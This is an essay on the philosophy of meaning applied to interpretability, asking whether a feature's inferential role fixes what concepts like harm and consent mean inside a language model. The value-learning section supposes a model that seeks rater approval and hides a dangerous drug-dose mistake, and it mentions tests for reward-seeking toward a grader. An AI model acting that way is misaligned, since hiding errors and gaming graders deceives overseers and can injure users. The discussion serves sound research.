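# Can the Inferential Role of an Internal Feature Fix What a Model's Value Concepts Mean?

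## What it would mean to find a concept of harm inside a model

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained model between its input and its output. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn their internal workings from data, so researchers have to find out afterwards what the parts do. They report finding patterns of internal activity that they label with value words such as "harm", "honesty" or "deception". They usually base the label on which inputs activate the pattern and on how the model's output changes when they strengthen or remove it. This is close to what philosophers call the inferential role of a concept, meaning what leads a system to apply the concept, what the system infers from it and what the system does as a result. Whether such a role is enough to make a pattern mean harm, in the sense people give the word, directly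 affects whether a developer can tell which values a model has learned.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide a clear case in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They gave chat models harmful and harmless requests and recorded the models' internal state at the last token of each request (a token is a word or a piece of one). The states for the two groups formed separate clusters, and what they call the harmfulness direction runs from the centre of the harmless cluster to the centre of the harmful one. They then took a harmless request, how to make a cake, and added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model was told to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. It answered "No" without intervention, but "Certainly" when the researchers pushed its internal state along the harmfulness direction.

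The unusual answer words are meant to distinguish a direction about harm from one that merely triggers refusal. Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, so a refusal direction would also make a model turn down the cake request, and an observer could mistake it for a harm direction. In this test, "No", a word associated with refusal, is the answer for a harmless request. When Zhao and colleagues pushed the model along a separate refusal direction, the answer stayed "No". Readings taken without any pushing are consistent with this result. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), the alignment of a model's state with a harm direction starts near zero in the early layers. It rises through the middle layers on harmful prompts but stays close to zero on average for benign ones.

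More than one label fits the facts about such a direction. The natural label is the model's concept of harm, but the direction might also stand for text that sounds dangerous, or for what raters disapprove of. Raters are the people whom developers ask to judge a model's answers during training. Knowing what researchers are measuring helps show what could justify one label over the others.

### Activations, features and the tools for studying them

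A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The numbers an input produces at a given point in the model are called the model's activations at that point. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because layers add to the total rather than replacing it, an early layer's output can still influence a much later layer.

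A list of numbers is also a point in a space with one dimension per entry, typically thousands. Much interpretability work assumes that models encode properties of the input as directions in this space, so that a state further along a direction represents more of the property. Such a direction is the standard example of a feature. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) find good support for the claim that models encode some properties this way, but also evidence that some models encode other properties differently.

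Write $h$ for an activation and $v$ for a direction. The degree to which $h$ points along $v$ is

$$p = \frac{h \cdot v}{\|h\|\,\|v\|}$$

Here $h \cdot v$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing, and $\|h\|$ is the length of $h$. The result lies between −1 and 1, and it is zero when the two are at right angles. This is the quantity that *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* follows from layer to layer. Strengthening the feature means adding a multiple of the direction to the activation:

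$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and a negative value reverses its direction. Researchers call this steering. They usually obtain $v$ by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones (*HARC*, 2026).

Suppose, in two dimensions, that activations average (5, 3) for harmful requests and (2, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives $v$ = (0.6, 0.8). A cake request with activation (4, −3) has $h \cdot v$ = 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so $p$ = 0. Adding $5v$, which is (3, 4), changes the activation to (7, 1). Its product with $v$ is 5 and its length is about 7.07, so $p$ rises to about 0.71. The later layers now receive a state with a large component along the harm direction, although the request is still about cake.

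A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. Its builder supplies examples labeled, for instance, "harmful" or "harmless", and the probe learns to predict those labels, so it can find only properties that someone chose to look for. A cut-off on $p$ is about the simplest possible probe.

A sparse autoencoder is a small two-layer network that converts each activation into a much longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, and then rebuilds the activation from the nonzero entries. Each entry has its own direction but no label until a person or another model names it by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses the best-known example, a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in images.

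An intervention changes an activation to see what changes downstream. Steering is one form, and others delete a direction from the activation or replace it with an activation from a run on a different input. Interventions matter because a probe detects only correlation. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the model's output.

### Carrier, content and use

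Researchers use the word "feature" both for units of a model's own computation and for properties of the input that people can name. They disagree partly about which of these they are looking for. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher of cognitive science, quotes founding papers in the field that describe features as directions in activation space or as things that a network's weights connect, but also, sometimes in the same paper, as the colour red or the eyes and whiskers of a cat. People may have no word for a feature in the first sense, whereas naming a feature in the second sense is part of finding it. Sparse autoencoders divide the same activations into more or fewer features depending on the experimenter's settings, which looks like a failure to anyone seeking the model's true units. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg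 and colleagues, 2025) replies that a network need not have one correct decomposition, and that different ones may serve different explanatory aims. The first sense is better suited to questions of meaning, because only something internal to the model, such as a direction, can be about something and be wrong about it.

Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle and what it is about the content. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. This distinction separates three questions that a phrase like "we found the harm feature" conflates: which internal item carries the concept, what that item is about, and whether the model acts on it.

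The clustering in the cake experiment helps locate a carrier, and the steering shows that the model's answers depend on it, but neither finding settles the carrier's content. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, shows how much progress is possible on the other two questions. On Yetman's account, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A street map of Toronto meets these conditions for someone who navigates by it, but not for someone who could only mop up milk with it. The map also carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but it does not represent the ink, because the navigator's behaviour has nothing to do with ink.

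These conditions rule out correlations that play no part in the model's behaviour. They are much less effective at ruling out a rival property that accompanies harm throughout that behaviour. If, in every case studied, raters dislike exactly the requests that harm people, then behaviour related to harm is also related to disapproval, and one direction meets the conditions for both. Yetman takes no position on what language models represent, including whether they represent only features of text or also features of the wider world.

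*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) extends the point with an imagined representation, X. Researchers know its neighbours, and they know that certain mathematical proofs, musical passages and social interactions activate it and that strengthening it systematically changes word choice and planning. They could know all this and still have no compact answer to what X represents. The harm direction feels different because the English word "harm" is available as a label, but that does not show that the direction has the word's content.

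A feature's content has effects that an experiment can detect. The Golden Gate Bridge feature might have been a feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks. As Beckmann and Queloz recount, the original researchers checked that it activated most strongly only when that bridge was present. The check worked because anyone can list other bridges and landmarks. A similar check on harm needs cases in which harm is present without the things that usually accompany it, and cases in which those things are present without harm.

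### How a representation can be wrong

Such cases also matter because a state has content only if it can be in error. A thermometer reading of 30 degrees is about the temperature only if it can be wrong about the temperature. A state that counted as correct whatever caused it would not be about anything in particular. A representation with content therefore has conditions under which applying it is correct or mistaken. A concept's reference is the thing or property it picks out. Two representations can have the same reference and still differ in content. "San Francisco's most famous landmark" and "the Golden Gate Bridge" refer to the same structure, but the first phrase would stop applying to the bridge if the city built something more famous.

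*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) restates a difficulty in explaining error that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in the 1980s and called the disjunction problem. Suppose dogs normally cause a certain internal state, and one evening a horse in poor light causes it too. If a state represents whatever causes it, then this one represents "dog, or horse in poor light", and there was no error. Yet we would like to say that the state represents dogs and misrepresented the horse. A related problem is deciding which cause the state represents, since the light reflected from the dog and the image on the retina also cause it.

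A harm direction results from an even longer chain of causes. Someone suffers an injury, people write about it with alarm or blame, developers collect alarming requests into datasets, and raters give low scores to answers that help with those requests. The direction could be about something at any of these stages.

There is evidence that at least some probes for harm detect dangerous-sounding text rather than harm itself. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that distinguished malicious prompts from benign ones almost perfectly. They then rewrote the malicious prompts to remove the danger but keep the phrasing, for example by changing a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes classified at most 37 percent of the rewritten prompts as benign. They also wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of a set of innocent questions with menacing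 vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

Those false alarms were errors if the content is harm, but not if it is "text that sounds dangerous", since the question about Python does contain the word "kill". The activations are the same on either description, so we can't count the mistakes without first assuming what the content is.

A probe picks up whatever best separates its training examples, so its failure may be due more to poor examples than to a poor representation in the model. Such a failure therefore doesn't show that every harm direction is a detector of menacing words. Maruyama and Pace followed harm directions through the training of the open model Olmo 3 7B and found that harmful and harmless prompts were already easy to separate near the start, before the model could have learned what any of them meant. On test prompts that kept the wording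 pattern but removed the harm, the untrained model's directions did little better than chance. Easy separation is therefore weak evidence for a concept. The cake experiment is better evidence because a push along the direction changed the answer to a question about harm.

That result doesn't rule out the disapproval reading. In the text models learn from, the phrase "could cause harm" appears mostly in connection with things people object to, so a direction for "people would object to this" could well push the answer from "No" to "Certainly" too. Deleting the direction wouldn't rule out the disapproval reading either, because any loss in the model's handling of harm would also affect its handling of objections.

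*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reviews a three-part proposal by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for testing experimentally whether a model's internal state misrepresents a property. A successful probe shows that the state carries information about the property. If removing that information makes the model worse at a task, the model was using it. If pushing the state towards the true label makes the model better at the task, the state had misrepresented the property. The test works well for whether a noun is singular or plural, because grammar supplies the true label. For harm, the labels come from people's judgements, so correcting the state towards them would improve the model's performance whether the state was about harm or about the judgements.

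### Why value learning depends on the answer

Value learning means training a system to pursue what people value, using examples, feedback or written principles. The training covers a limited set of cases, and more than one value concept fits them. A model that avoids harm and a model that avoids what raters would call harm may behave identically on all these cases, because raters are right about most of them.

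Harm and rater disapproval diverge when raters are wrong. A crude satirical poem may displease raters and hurt nobody, while confident advice about a drug dose may satisfy a rater without medical training and injure the patient who follows it. A model that avoids harm has reason to point out the danger in the advice, but a model that avoids disapproval does not. It even has reason to hide the mistake if raters would disapprove on discovering it. The more a model's knowledge exceeds that of the people checking it, the more common these cases will be and the harder they will be to recognise.

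*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) encounters the same problem in a more mundane case. Suppose researchers train a model to believe that its grader, the process that scores its answers, prefers a compact style of Python code, and the model starts writing in that style. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that the user wants that style too and be trying to serve the user. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by training the model to believe that the grader and the user prefer different things, then seeing whose preference it follows.

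A tester can sometimes do the same with harm, by building cases in which harm and disapproval diverge. But the tester has to recognize that a case is harmful when raters do not, and the most worrying cases are those no one has thought to build. Much of the attraction of looking inside is that if one model represents harm and another represents disapproval, inspection might distinguish them before they ever behave differently. But inspection provides more facts of the kind already described, about what activates a direction and what the direction causes. Those facts can reveal a difference in content only to the extent that content depends on them.

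## The theory that a concept's role fixes its meaning

Inferential role semantics is the theory that a concept means what it does because of its inferential role, which many of the theory's defenders call its "conceptual role". Rival theories start from reference. They hold that people reason about cats as they do because the word "cat" stands for cats. Role theorists can accept that words refer, as Murzi and Steinberger explain in *Inferentialism* (2015), but they deny that reference comes first in the explanation.

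### The case of "and"

The theory works best for "and". Logic textbooks give the word two rules. The introduction rule allows anyone who accepts P and accepts Q to conclude "P and Q". The elimination rule allows anyone who accepts "P and Q" to conclude P, and likewise Q:

$$\frac{P \qquad Q}{P \text{ and } Q} \qquad\qquad \frac{P \text{ and } Q}{P} \qquad\qquad \frac{P \text{ and } Q}{Q}$$

If these steps never lead from truth to falsehood, the first rule implies that "P and Q" is true whenever both parts are true, and the second implies that it is true only then. Together, the rules fully determine when an "and" sentence is true, without our having to find an object that "and" stands for.

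The philosopher Gilbert Harman turned the rules into claims about psychology in "(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics", excerpted in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*. He argued that if reasoning alone fixes logical concepts, a concept expresses conjunction when it combines two thoughts into one that the thinker finds obviously and immediately implied by the pair, and that implies each of them in the same way. When an implication is immediate for a thinker, they strongly tend to accept the conclusion once they consider it, or else to give up a premise.

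Harman credits his colleague Scott Soames with a complication. Someone might accept any claim with a probability of at least 0.85. Two independent claims with a probability of 0.9 each pass this threshold, but their conjunction has a probability of 0.81 and fails. This person would accept P and accept Q but not accept "P and Q", without misunderstanding "and". Harman replied that people do not accept beliefs by a purely probabilistic rule. Language models, however, produce probabilities for the next token, so a tester looking for the introduction rule for "and" in a model must first decide what counts as the model accepting a claim.

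### From "and" to words about the world

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* applies the same pattern to "vixen". To have the concept is to be prepared to move from "x is a female fox" to "x is a vixen", and from there to "x is a mammal". But someone could make these moves without being able to tell a fox from a dog. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, whose work is the source of much of the theory, therefore recognised three kinds of move. A language-entry move goes from the world to a thought, as when a nurse sees a rash and judges that the drug is hurting the patient. A second kind goes from one thought to another, as when the nurse infers that another dose would hurt the patient more. A language-exit move goes from thought to action, as when the nurse withholds the dose. Murzi and Steinberger warn that without entry and exit moves, the system of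 inferences might fail to connect with the world.

Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars never clearly explained what these moves are. The same objection applies to interpretability, because activations in a model influence one another in many ways and researchers have to say which of those influences are inferences.

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, shows what an answer in causal terms might look like. He imagines an internal symbol, an arrow, in the stored sentence "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal". The arrow means "if … then" if the sentence interacts with others in the right way:

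- Together with "Felix is a cat", it tends to make the system write down "Felix is an animal".
- Together with "Felix is not an animal", it tends to make the system write down "Felix is not a cat".
- The question "Is Felix an animal?" tends to start a search for "Felix is a cat".

None of these descriptions mentions what the arrow means, so the account isn't circular. It leaves out most of the symbol's effects, because a conceptual role includes only the causes and effects that matter to inference, decision and the like. Block compares this with the culinary role of herring, which includes how herring affect human dining but not whether they amuse penguins. If strengthening a harm feature also makes a model write shorter sentences, that effect presumably isn't part of the feature's role. Block admits that drawing this line without using words like "means" or "infers" is daunting.

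An advantage of the theory is that it explains how people learn terms they can define only through one another. *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block, 1997) gives the example of Newtonian mechanics. Students learn "force," "mass" and related terms together by using them to solve problems, rather than learning "force" from a definition that avoids the other terms.

### Writing out the role of consent

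Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and David Lewis around 1970 supplied a method for defining such terms without going round in a circle. Applied to a concept, it has four steps:

1. Write down everything the concept does, as one long statement, $T(\text{consent})$.
2. Replace the concept's name with a variable, which gives $T(x)$.
3. Claim that something fits the description: there is an $x$ such that $T(x)$.
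4. Identify the concept with whatever fits: the concept of consent is the $x$ such that $T(x)$.

Lewis compared this to a detective who tells the story of a murder using the letters X, Y and Z for the unknown culprits. The listeners understand the letters because they know what X, Y and Z did.

For consent to surgery, the statement might describe a thinker with some internal item $x$ and specify when the thinker applies $x$ and what follows.

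- **What establishes it.** The thinker applies $x$ on judging that a patient is competent to decide, knows what the operation involves and agrees to it free from pressure. On learning that the patient was delirious, that the surgeon hid a serious risk or that relatives made threats, the thinker stops applying $x$, whatever the patient signed.
- **What follows from it.** Cutting someone open would ordinarily wrong them. On applying $x$, the thinker judges that this surgeon may perform this operation. A thinker who is the surgeon goes ahead only while $x$ applies.
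- **How it ends.** If the patient changes their mind before the anaesthetic, the thinker stops applying $x$ and judges that the permission has gone. Preparations that the patient had agreed to do not become wrongs in retrospect.

Chrisman (2017), in *Conceptual Role Accounts of Meaning in Metaethics*, sketches part of the role of "is wrong" in the same style, as a list of transitions. One is from believing that something is wrong to intending not to do it.

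The method doesn't require the thinker to be human. In a model, $x$ would be a feature, or several working together, and the statement also gives a list of tests for it. A feature for signatures would fail because it would stay active for the delirious patient. One for agreeable language would fail because it would respond to a frightened "yes, of course", and one for permitted acts in general would fail because it would also be active when someone walks past a stranger, which needs no consent. A direction obtained by subtracting one average activation from another has so far passed, at most, part of the first clause.

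The list uses other value words, such as "wrong" and "may". Lewis's method can replace those with variables too and define all the terms together, but each replacement removes information that helps identify the concepts. Without the value words, the statement is roughly that informed, unforced agreement produces $x$, that $x$ moves an act from category $y$ to category $z$, and that withdrawal moves it back. A bank's payment system fits that description. A cardholder's agreement to a subscription creates an authorisation, the authorisation moves a charge from "blocked" to "allowed", and cancelling reverses this. Consent differs from a payment authorisation because wronging someone also involves such things as blame, apology and compensation. A description that picks out consent must therefore include much of the rest of morality.

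Lewis also required that exactly one thing fit the description, or at least that one thing fit it better than anything else. A model may not meet this requirement, because several features might each fill part of the role.

### Narrow roles, wide roles and two-factor theories

The statement about consent begins with a judgement about a patient, but it doesn't specify whether the patient is part of the concept's role. A narrow role includes only what happens inside the system, while a wide role also includes the system's links to things outside it. Block calls these "short-armed" and "long-armed" roles, and his own are short-armed, stopping roughly at the skin. Harman insisted on long-armed roles, in which something is the concept of red partly because it is involved in perceiving red objects.

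A language model's closest equivalent to a person's skin is the boundary where tokens enter and leave. The narrow role of a consent feature would stay within that boundary, starting from text that describes a patient as informed. Its wide role would start from the informed patients themselves, include the people who wrote about them, and end with whatever the model's answers lead someone to do.

Block's case for separating the two parts rests on examples like these sentences:

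- I am in danger of being run over.
- Ned Block is in danger of being run over.

When Block says "I am in danger" and "Block is in danger", both sentences are about the same man and are true in the same circumstances. Only the first is sure to make him jump aside, because he might have forgotten who he is. Two people who each think "I am in danger" will both jump, although their thoughts are about different people. The internal role explains what people do, while truth also depends on reference. Two-factor theories therefore give meaning two components: a narrow, or "short-armed", role and a relation between the representation and what it refers to. Harman needed only one factor because his "long-armed" roles already extended to the things referred to. Block suspects that the dispute may be merely verbal, since a long-armed role can be divided into a short-armed role and something much like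 a theory of reference.

On a two-factor theory, inspecting a model can reveal the first component and leave the second undecided. But Block also argues that a term's internal role determines how the term gets its referent, though not what the referent is. He borrows a story from the philosopher Saul Kripke in which Moses was an Egyptian fig merchant who did none of the things the Bible describes. People who hear the story conclude that Moses didn't do those things, not that he never existed. This shows that they use the name for a particular man, whatever he did, rather than for whoever fits the description.

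A tester could run a similar test for harm by describing a town where everyone, raters included, approves of a food additive that slowly destroys people's kidneys. If a model's harm feature stays active, and the model still infers that the additive should be banned, the feature is working as a concept of injury would. If the feature fades as approval rises, disapproval is the better label. The test would help decide between the rival readings of the harm direction, using only facts about internal role.

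The result would still need careful interpretation because, as Block points out, reactions to imagined cases have many sources. Early critics of the theory that minds are brains thought there was something wrong with the sentence "I just drank a glass of H₂O", probably because it mixes scientific and everyday words. A model might likewise give the standard answer about harm because such answers are common in text, while a different feature governs its conduct. Block is also more cautious in a later encyclopedia entry than in the 1986 paper, writing that nothing in role theory itself restricts which roles can go with which truth conditions. If so, even a perfect match in narrow role leaves open what a model's concept refers to.

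### Do language models have the right roles?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use the theory to argue that models trained only on text have probably captured important parts of meaning. They are responding to a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people on land. The octopus could use the word "coconut" in the right places and still be unable to pick out a coconut. Bender and Koller conclude that text alone cannot teach meaning, because it does not show what words refer to.

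Piantadosi and Hill reply that reference can't be what gives words meaning in general, because "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful but refers to nothing. Postage stamps could be made of glass or, for intelligent ants, of pheromones, because what makes something a stamp is its connection with payment, letters and delivery. If meaning consists in such connections, we can tell whether a model has any only from the relations among its internal states, not from its architecture, training data or training objective.

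The negative half of this argument is convincing, because knowing that a developer trained a model to predict words doesn't tell us what internal relations the training produced. The positive half needs more support than the stamp example provides. The example shows that no visible feature makes something a stamp, but objects still either secure delivery in return for payment or don't, so the word can refer to the ones that do. Piantadosi and Hill themselves count reference as one optional aspect of a word's role, relevant to some concepts and not to others. It seems relevant to consent, since whether a patient agreed is a fact about the patient. For a concept like that, relations among internal states are only part of the role.

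Much of their evidence also concerns similarity, such as the finding that distances between a model's word representations match people's judgements. These distances are weak evidence about inference. "Permitted" and "forbidden" occur in much the same sentences, so their representations can lie close together even though opposite conclusions follow from them. To provide evidence about role, an experiment has to trace how one state leads to the next, as the cake experiment did for a single step.

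Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject the whole approach in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have meaning only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. If someone says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. The intention need not be conscious, as long as the thought that leads her to speak contains one of these concepts and not the other.

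They test role theory on "and", where it is strongest. They grant, for the sake of argument, that the two rules give the word its meaning and that models follow them. They still deny that a model's "and" means conjunction, because the letters P and Q in the rules are only placeholders. An electronic AND gate outputs 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, and the 1s may stand for high voltages or bright lamps. The pattern amounts to conjunction only if the inputs are claims that can be true or false. They hold that a model's sentences express no such claims, and that its "and" therefore doesn't join any.

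This argument defeats any attempt to fix the meaning of "and" first and build on it, but it is weaker against a theory that covers all concepts at once. The inputs to an isolated gate have no further connections, whereas "Felix is a cat" leads a model to "Felix is an animal" and away from "Felix is a dog". Someone who holds that theory says these connections give the sentences their content. To deny this, Hattiangadi and Schoubye need a separate argument that a model's sentences express nothing.

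One of their reasons is that a model encodes the characters of "bat" as the same vector (the same list of numbers) whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true where a token enters the model, but not in later layers. As Arai and Tsugawa (2024) point out in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, the word "bank" has different representations in texts about rivers and texts about finance. Interpretability researchers find many of their features in these later, context-dependent states. Another reason is that training teaches models only to predict tokens, so any beliefs they have must be about tokens. Piantadosi and Hill's negative argument, that the training objective does not show what a model learned in order to meet it, applies here.

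A conclusion about outputs may not apply to features. Sellars's *Meaning as Functional Classification* opens with Harman's distinction between theories of meaning that start from language as the medium of thought and those that start from communication. Harman's own theory holds that the basic use of symbols is in calculation. A harm feature is not a message to anyone, so it could have content without any intention to communicate. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also explain what the speaker means by "bat" through the content of her concept. This leaves open where the concept gets its content, and role theory is one answer.

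### Roles as norms

According to Chrisman, every complete role theory faces four choices, the first of which is whether roles consist of the connections people actually make or the ones they ought to make. This section has so far assumed the former. Robert Brandom, whose *Making It Explicit* (1994) is the most developed version of the theory, chooses the latter. For Brandom, a claim's role consists of what a speaker who makes it is committed to and entitled to, by the norms of a community whose members keep track of one another's commitments. Most of the relevant inferences are what he calls material inferences, such as the step from "this is an apple" to "this is a fruit", which is good without a hidden premise about all apples.

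Arai and Tsugawa think this describes language models well. Models learn material inferences from text without anyone programming rules of logic into them. On their reading, the norms come from human feedback. Raters compare answers, and a second system learns from these comparisons to score answers. They think a low score works like the disapproval a community uses to enforce its rules.

But if raters' preferences make an answer correct, raters can't be wrong. Dangerous advice about a drug dose would become correct as soon as they preferred it, and there would be no difference between harm and disapproval. Brandom can avoid this because he distinguishes what people treat as correct from what is correct. Arai and Tsugawa mention the distinction, but their account of feedback relies only on what raters treat as correct. Raters also score whole answers, so a score does not show whether they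 objected to a premise, an inference or the tone, whereas Brandom's speakers hold one another to particular claims.

If Brandom is right, findings about a feature's activations are not enough to establish its role. Suppose a feature becomes active whenever a text mentions a signed form, and makes the model say that surgery may go ahead, even on the delirious patient. On a causal theory this is the feature's role, so the feature is a concept of signed agreement and the model has applied it correctly. On Brandom's theory, if the model takes part in the human practice of talking about consent, the norms of that practice apply to it and it has made a mistake. His version makes error easier to understand, but it places the standard for error in a community, so inspecting activations won't reveal it. Block declined to choose between actual and ideal roles. Actual roles include bad habits such as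 the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely, but ideal roles may be far removed from how anyone reasons.

Arai and Tsugawa suggest that an outside observer can describe as a disposition what participants experience as a norm. But the relevant dispositions would include how people challenge, correct and retract claims about consent, and those lie outside any one model. Inspecting a model could show whether it can follow the norms, but not that it is bound by them. For example, inspection could show whether a patient's withdrawal of consent cancels the permission throughout the model's later reasoning or only in its next sentence. Brandom reserves concepts for beings that can use them in giving and assessing reasons, and Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether language models qualify.

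## Holism and whether systems with different beliefs can share a concept

Whether roles consist of the inferences people make or the ones they ought to make, a role theorist has to say which inferences count towards a concept's meaning. Two nurses may agree about nearly everything that harms patients but disagree about a mild sedative. Ordinarily we would say that they share the concept of harm and hold different beliefs about the drug. Holism, the view that a concept's meaning depends on its links to all the system's other concepts, leaves no room for this description. The argument has five steps:

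1. A concept's meaning depends on at least some of the inferences a thinker makes with it.
2. No principled line separates the inferences that give the concept its meaning from those that merely reflect the thinker's beliefs.
3. So all the inferences a thinker makes with the concept contribute to its meaning.
4. Two thinkers who hold different beliefs about harm make different inferences with the concept.
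5. So they mean different things by "harm".

A difference in one word's meaning also spreads to other words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) traces this spread through a chain of inferences from "squirrel" to "animal", then to "koala" and "Australia". If the argument is sound, no two people share any concept, and no model shares one with a person.

Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, explains why holism is hard to accept. Suppose one person infers "dangerous" from "rattling snake" and another does not. If holism is true, they mean different things by "snake", so they don't disagree when one asserts that rattling snakes are dangerous and the other denies it. Nobody can change their mind either, because the sentence they now reject no longer means what it meant when they accepted it. In value learning, a developer couldn't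 correct a model's mistake about whether a drug dose is harmful, because the training would only replace one concept with another.

### Quine and the missing line

An obvious way to block the argument is to count only inferences that hold because of what the words mean. The step from "bachelor" to "unmarried" would count, but not the step to "untidy". Philosophers call a statement analytic if it is true because of meaning alone, and synthetic if its truth also depends on the facts. Quine (1951) argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that this division has no sound basis.

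Quine looked for an explanation of "analytic" that did not already assume the idea. We could call a statement analytic if replacing words with synonyms turns it into a truth of logic, as "no bachelor is married" becomes "no unmarried man is married". But then we have to explain synonyms, perhaps as expressions that can replace each other without turning a truth into a falsehood. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" pass this test if every animal with one has the other, yet they differ in meaning. To exclude them, we must require that the replacement necessarily preserve truth, and he thought we understand that sort of necessity only through analyticity. The lecture notes *Quine's Two Dogmas* describe the result as a tight circle of definitions.

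Many claims about harm are hard to classify as matters of meaning or matters of fact. "Harming people leaves them worse off" looks like a matter of meaning, and "smoking harms smokers" looks like a matter of fact, but "destroying someone's reputation harms them even if they never find out" could be either. Someone who rejects this last claim may have an unusual concept of harm or an unusual opinion about reputations, and it is hard to say what evidence would decide between the two.

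### The argument from brown cows

Fodor and Lepore's 1991 paper *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* added an argument that does not rely on holism's consequences being strange. It starts from compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Compositionality explains how people understand sentences they have never met, and why a language that can express "John loves Mary" can also express "Mary loves John".

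The meaning of "brown cow" comes from the meanings of "brown" and "cow". But if someone believes that brown cows are dangerous, the inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" is part of the phrase's inferential role, and it does not seem to come from the role of either word. Fodor and Lepore conclude that meanings are not inferential roles, because meanings are compositional and inferential roles are not.

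They argue that treating roles as probabilities doesn't help. Suppose there are 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, with ten brown cows in both groups. Nine of the brown cows are dangerous, and nothing else in either group is. A cow then has a 0.9 per cent chance of being dangerous, and so does a brown thing, but a brown cow has a 90 per cent chance. Nobody could work out the last figure from the other two.

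A role theorist can restore compositionality by counting only analytic inferences, since "brown cow" inherits the inference to "animal" from "cow". But this relies on the analytic/synthetic distinction, which Quine attacked. Fodor and Lepore therefore think that anyone who accepts compositionality must either defend the distinction or give up role theory. They do not endorse holism, and they object that the argument for it is a slippery slope. Even if there is no principled line between inferences that determine meaning and those that don't, it doesn't follow that all of them do. They are more sympathetic to rival theories that start from reference.

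Block replies that a holist can put the missing inference into the role of a single word. If the role of "snake" includes the step to "dangerous if rattling", then the role of "rattling snake" follows from the roles of its parts after all. Block reports that Fodor and Lepore, in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), object that this would make "rattling snakes are dangerous" analytic, which they call "perfectly mad". Block answers that the two sides disagree about exactly this question of whether danger is part of the meaning.

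He is right that the argument adds little to the original complaint about holism. But his solution has a drawback, which he accepts. It shows that some function maps the roles of words to the roles of phrases, but not how a thinker builds one from the other. Interpretability researchers need to know how. If a model represents "harm to animals" by combining a harm feature with an animal feature, they want to know what the harm feature contributes to every such combination. It would not help them to be told that the harm feature's role already includes all the model's beliefs about animals.

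### A privileged core of inferences

Boghossian (1993), in *Does an Inferential Role Semantics Rest Upon a Mistake?*, defends the option that Fodor and Lepore consider hopeless, which is to let only some inferences fix meaning. If words have definite meanings, as Fodor and Lepore believe, there are facts about which words mean the same. Suppose a speaker uses "dog" and an invented word, "shmog", with the same meaning. Then "whatever is a dog is a shmog" is analytic, or true because of what it means, in that speaker's language. Fodor and Lepore use this example in their own book to show that even a theory based on habits of saying "dog" near dogs produces analytic sentences, so they can hardly object to role theory for producing them too.

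Boghossian also denies that the core has to consist of analytic inferences. A theorist may hold that nobody means dog by "dog" unless they are prepared to infer "animal" from it. This requires people to treat the inference as valid, but it doesn't require the inference to be valid. Similarly, having the concept of harm could require a tendency to infer "he harmed her" from "he broke her leg", even though that inference arguably fails when a surgeon breaks a badly healed bone to straighten it.

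Fodor and Lepore responded that Quine had shown there are no inferences that people must accept in order to mean what they do. Boghossian pointed out that this assumes role theory is false, since role theory is the view that there are such inferences. His defence succeeds against the charge that a core of such inferences is impossible, but he admits that nobody has come close to specifying a plausible one.

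Block shows how easily a core can be too small. "Cats are grown-up kittens" sounds analytic, but so does "dogs are grown-up puppies". If we ignore the particular words, the two sentences have the same structure, so they cannot distinguish cats from dogs. Value words have the same problem. "Honesty is a virtue" and "people have reason to trust the honest" remain plausible with "loyalty" and "loyal" in place of "honesty" and "honest". Adding more specific inferences separates the two concepts but increases the risk of excluding people who have the concept. Someone who thinks a kind lie to a dying man isn't dishonest surely still has the concept of honesty.

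### Similarity in place of identity

Perhaps people never share exactly the same concept and need only similar ones. In *Neurosemantics*, Churchland (2009) asks how to map one person's concepts onto another's while preserving meaning. His answer is to treat a concept as a region in a space with many dimensions. In a space for faces, one dimension might be nose width, and faces that look alike would lie close together. Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019), in *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, show each concept's region with a prototype, or most typical example, at its centre. Two people have similar concepts if their regions occupy similar positions.

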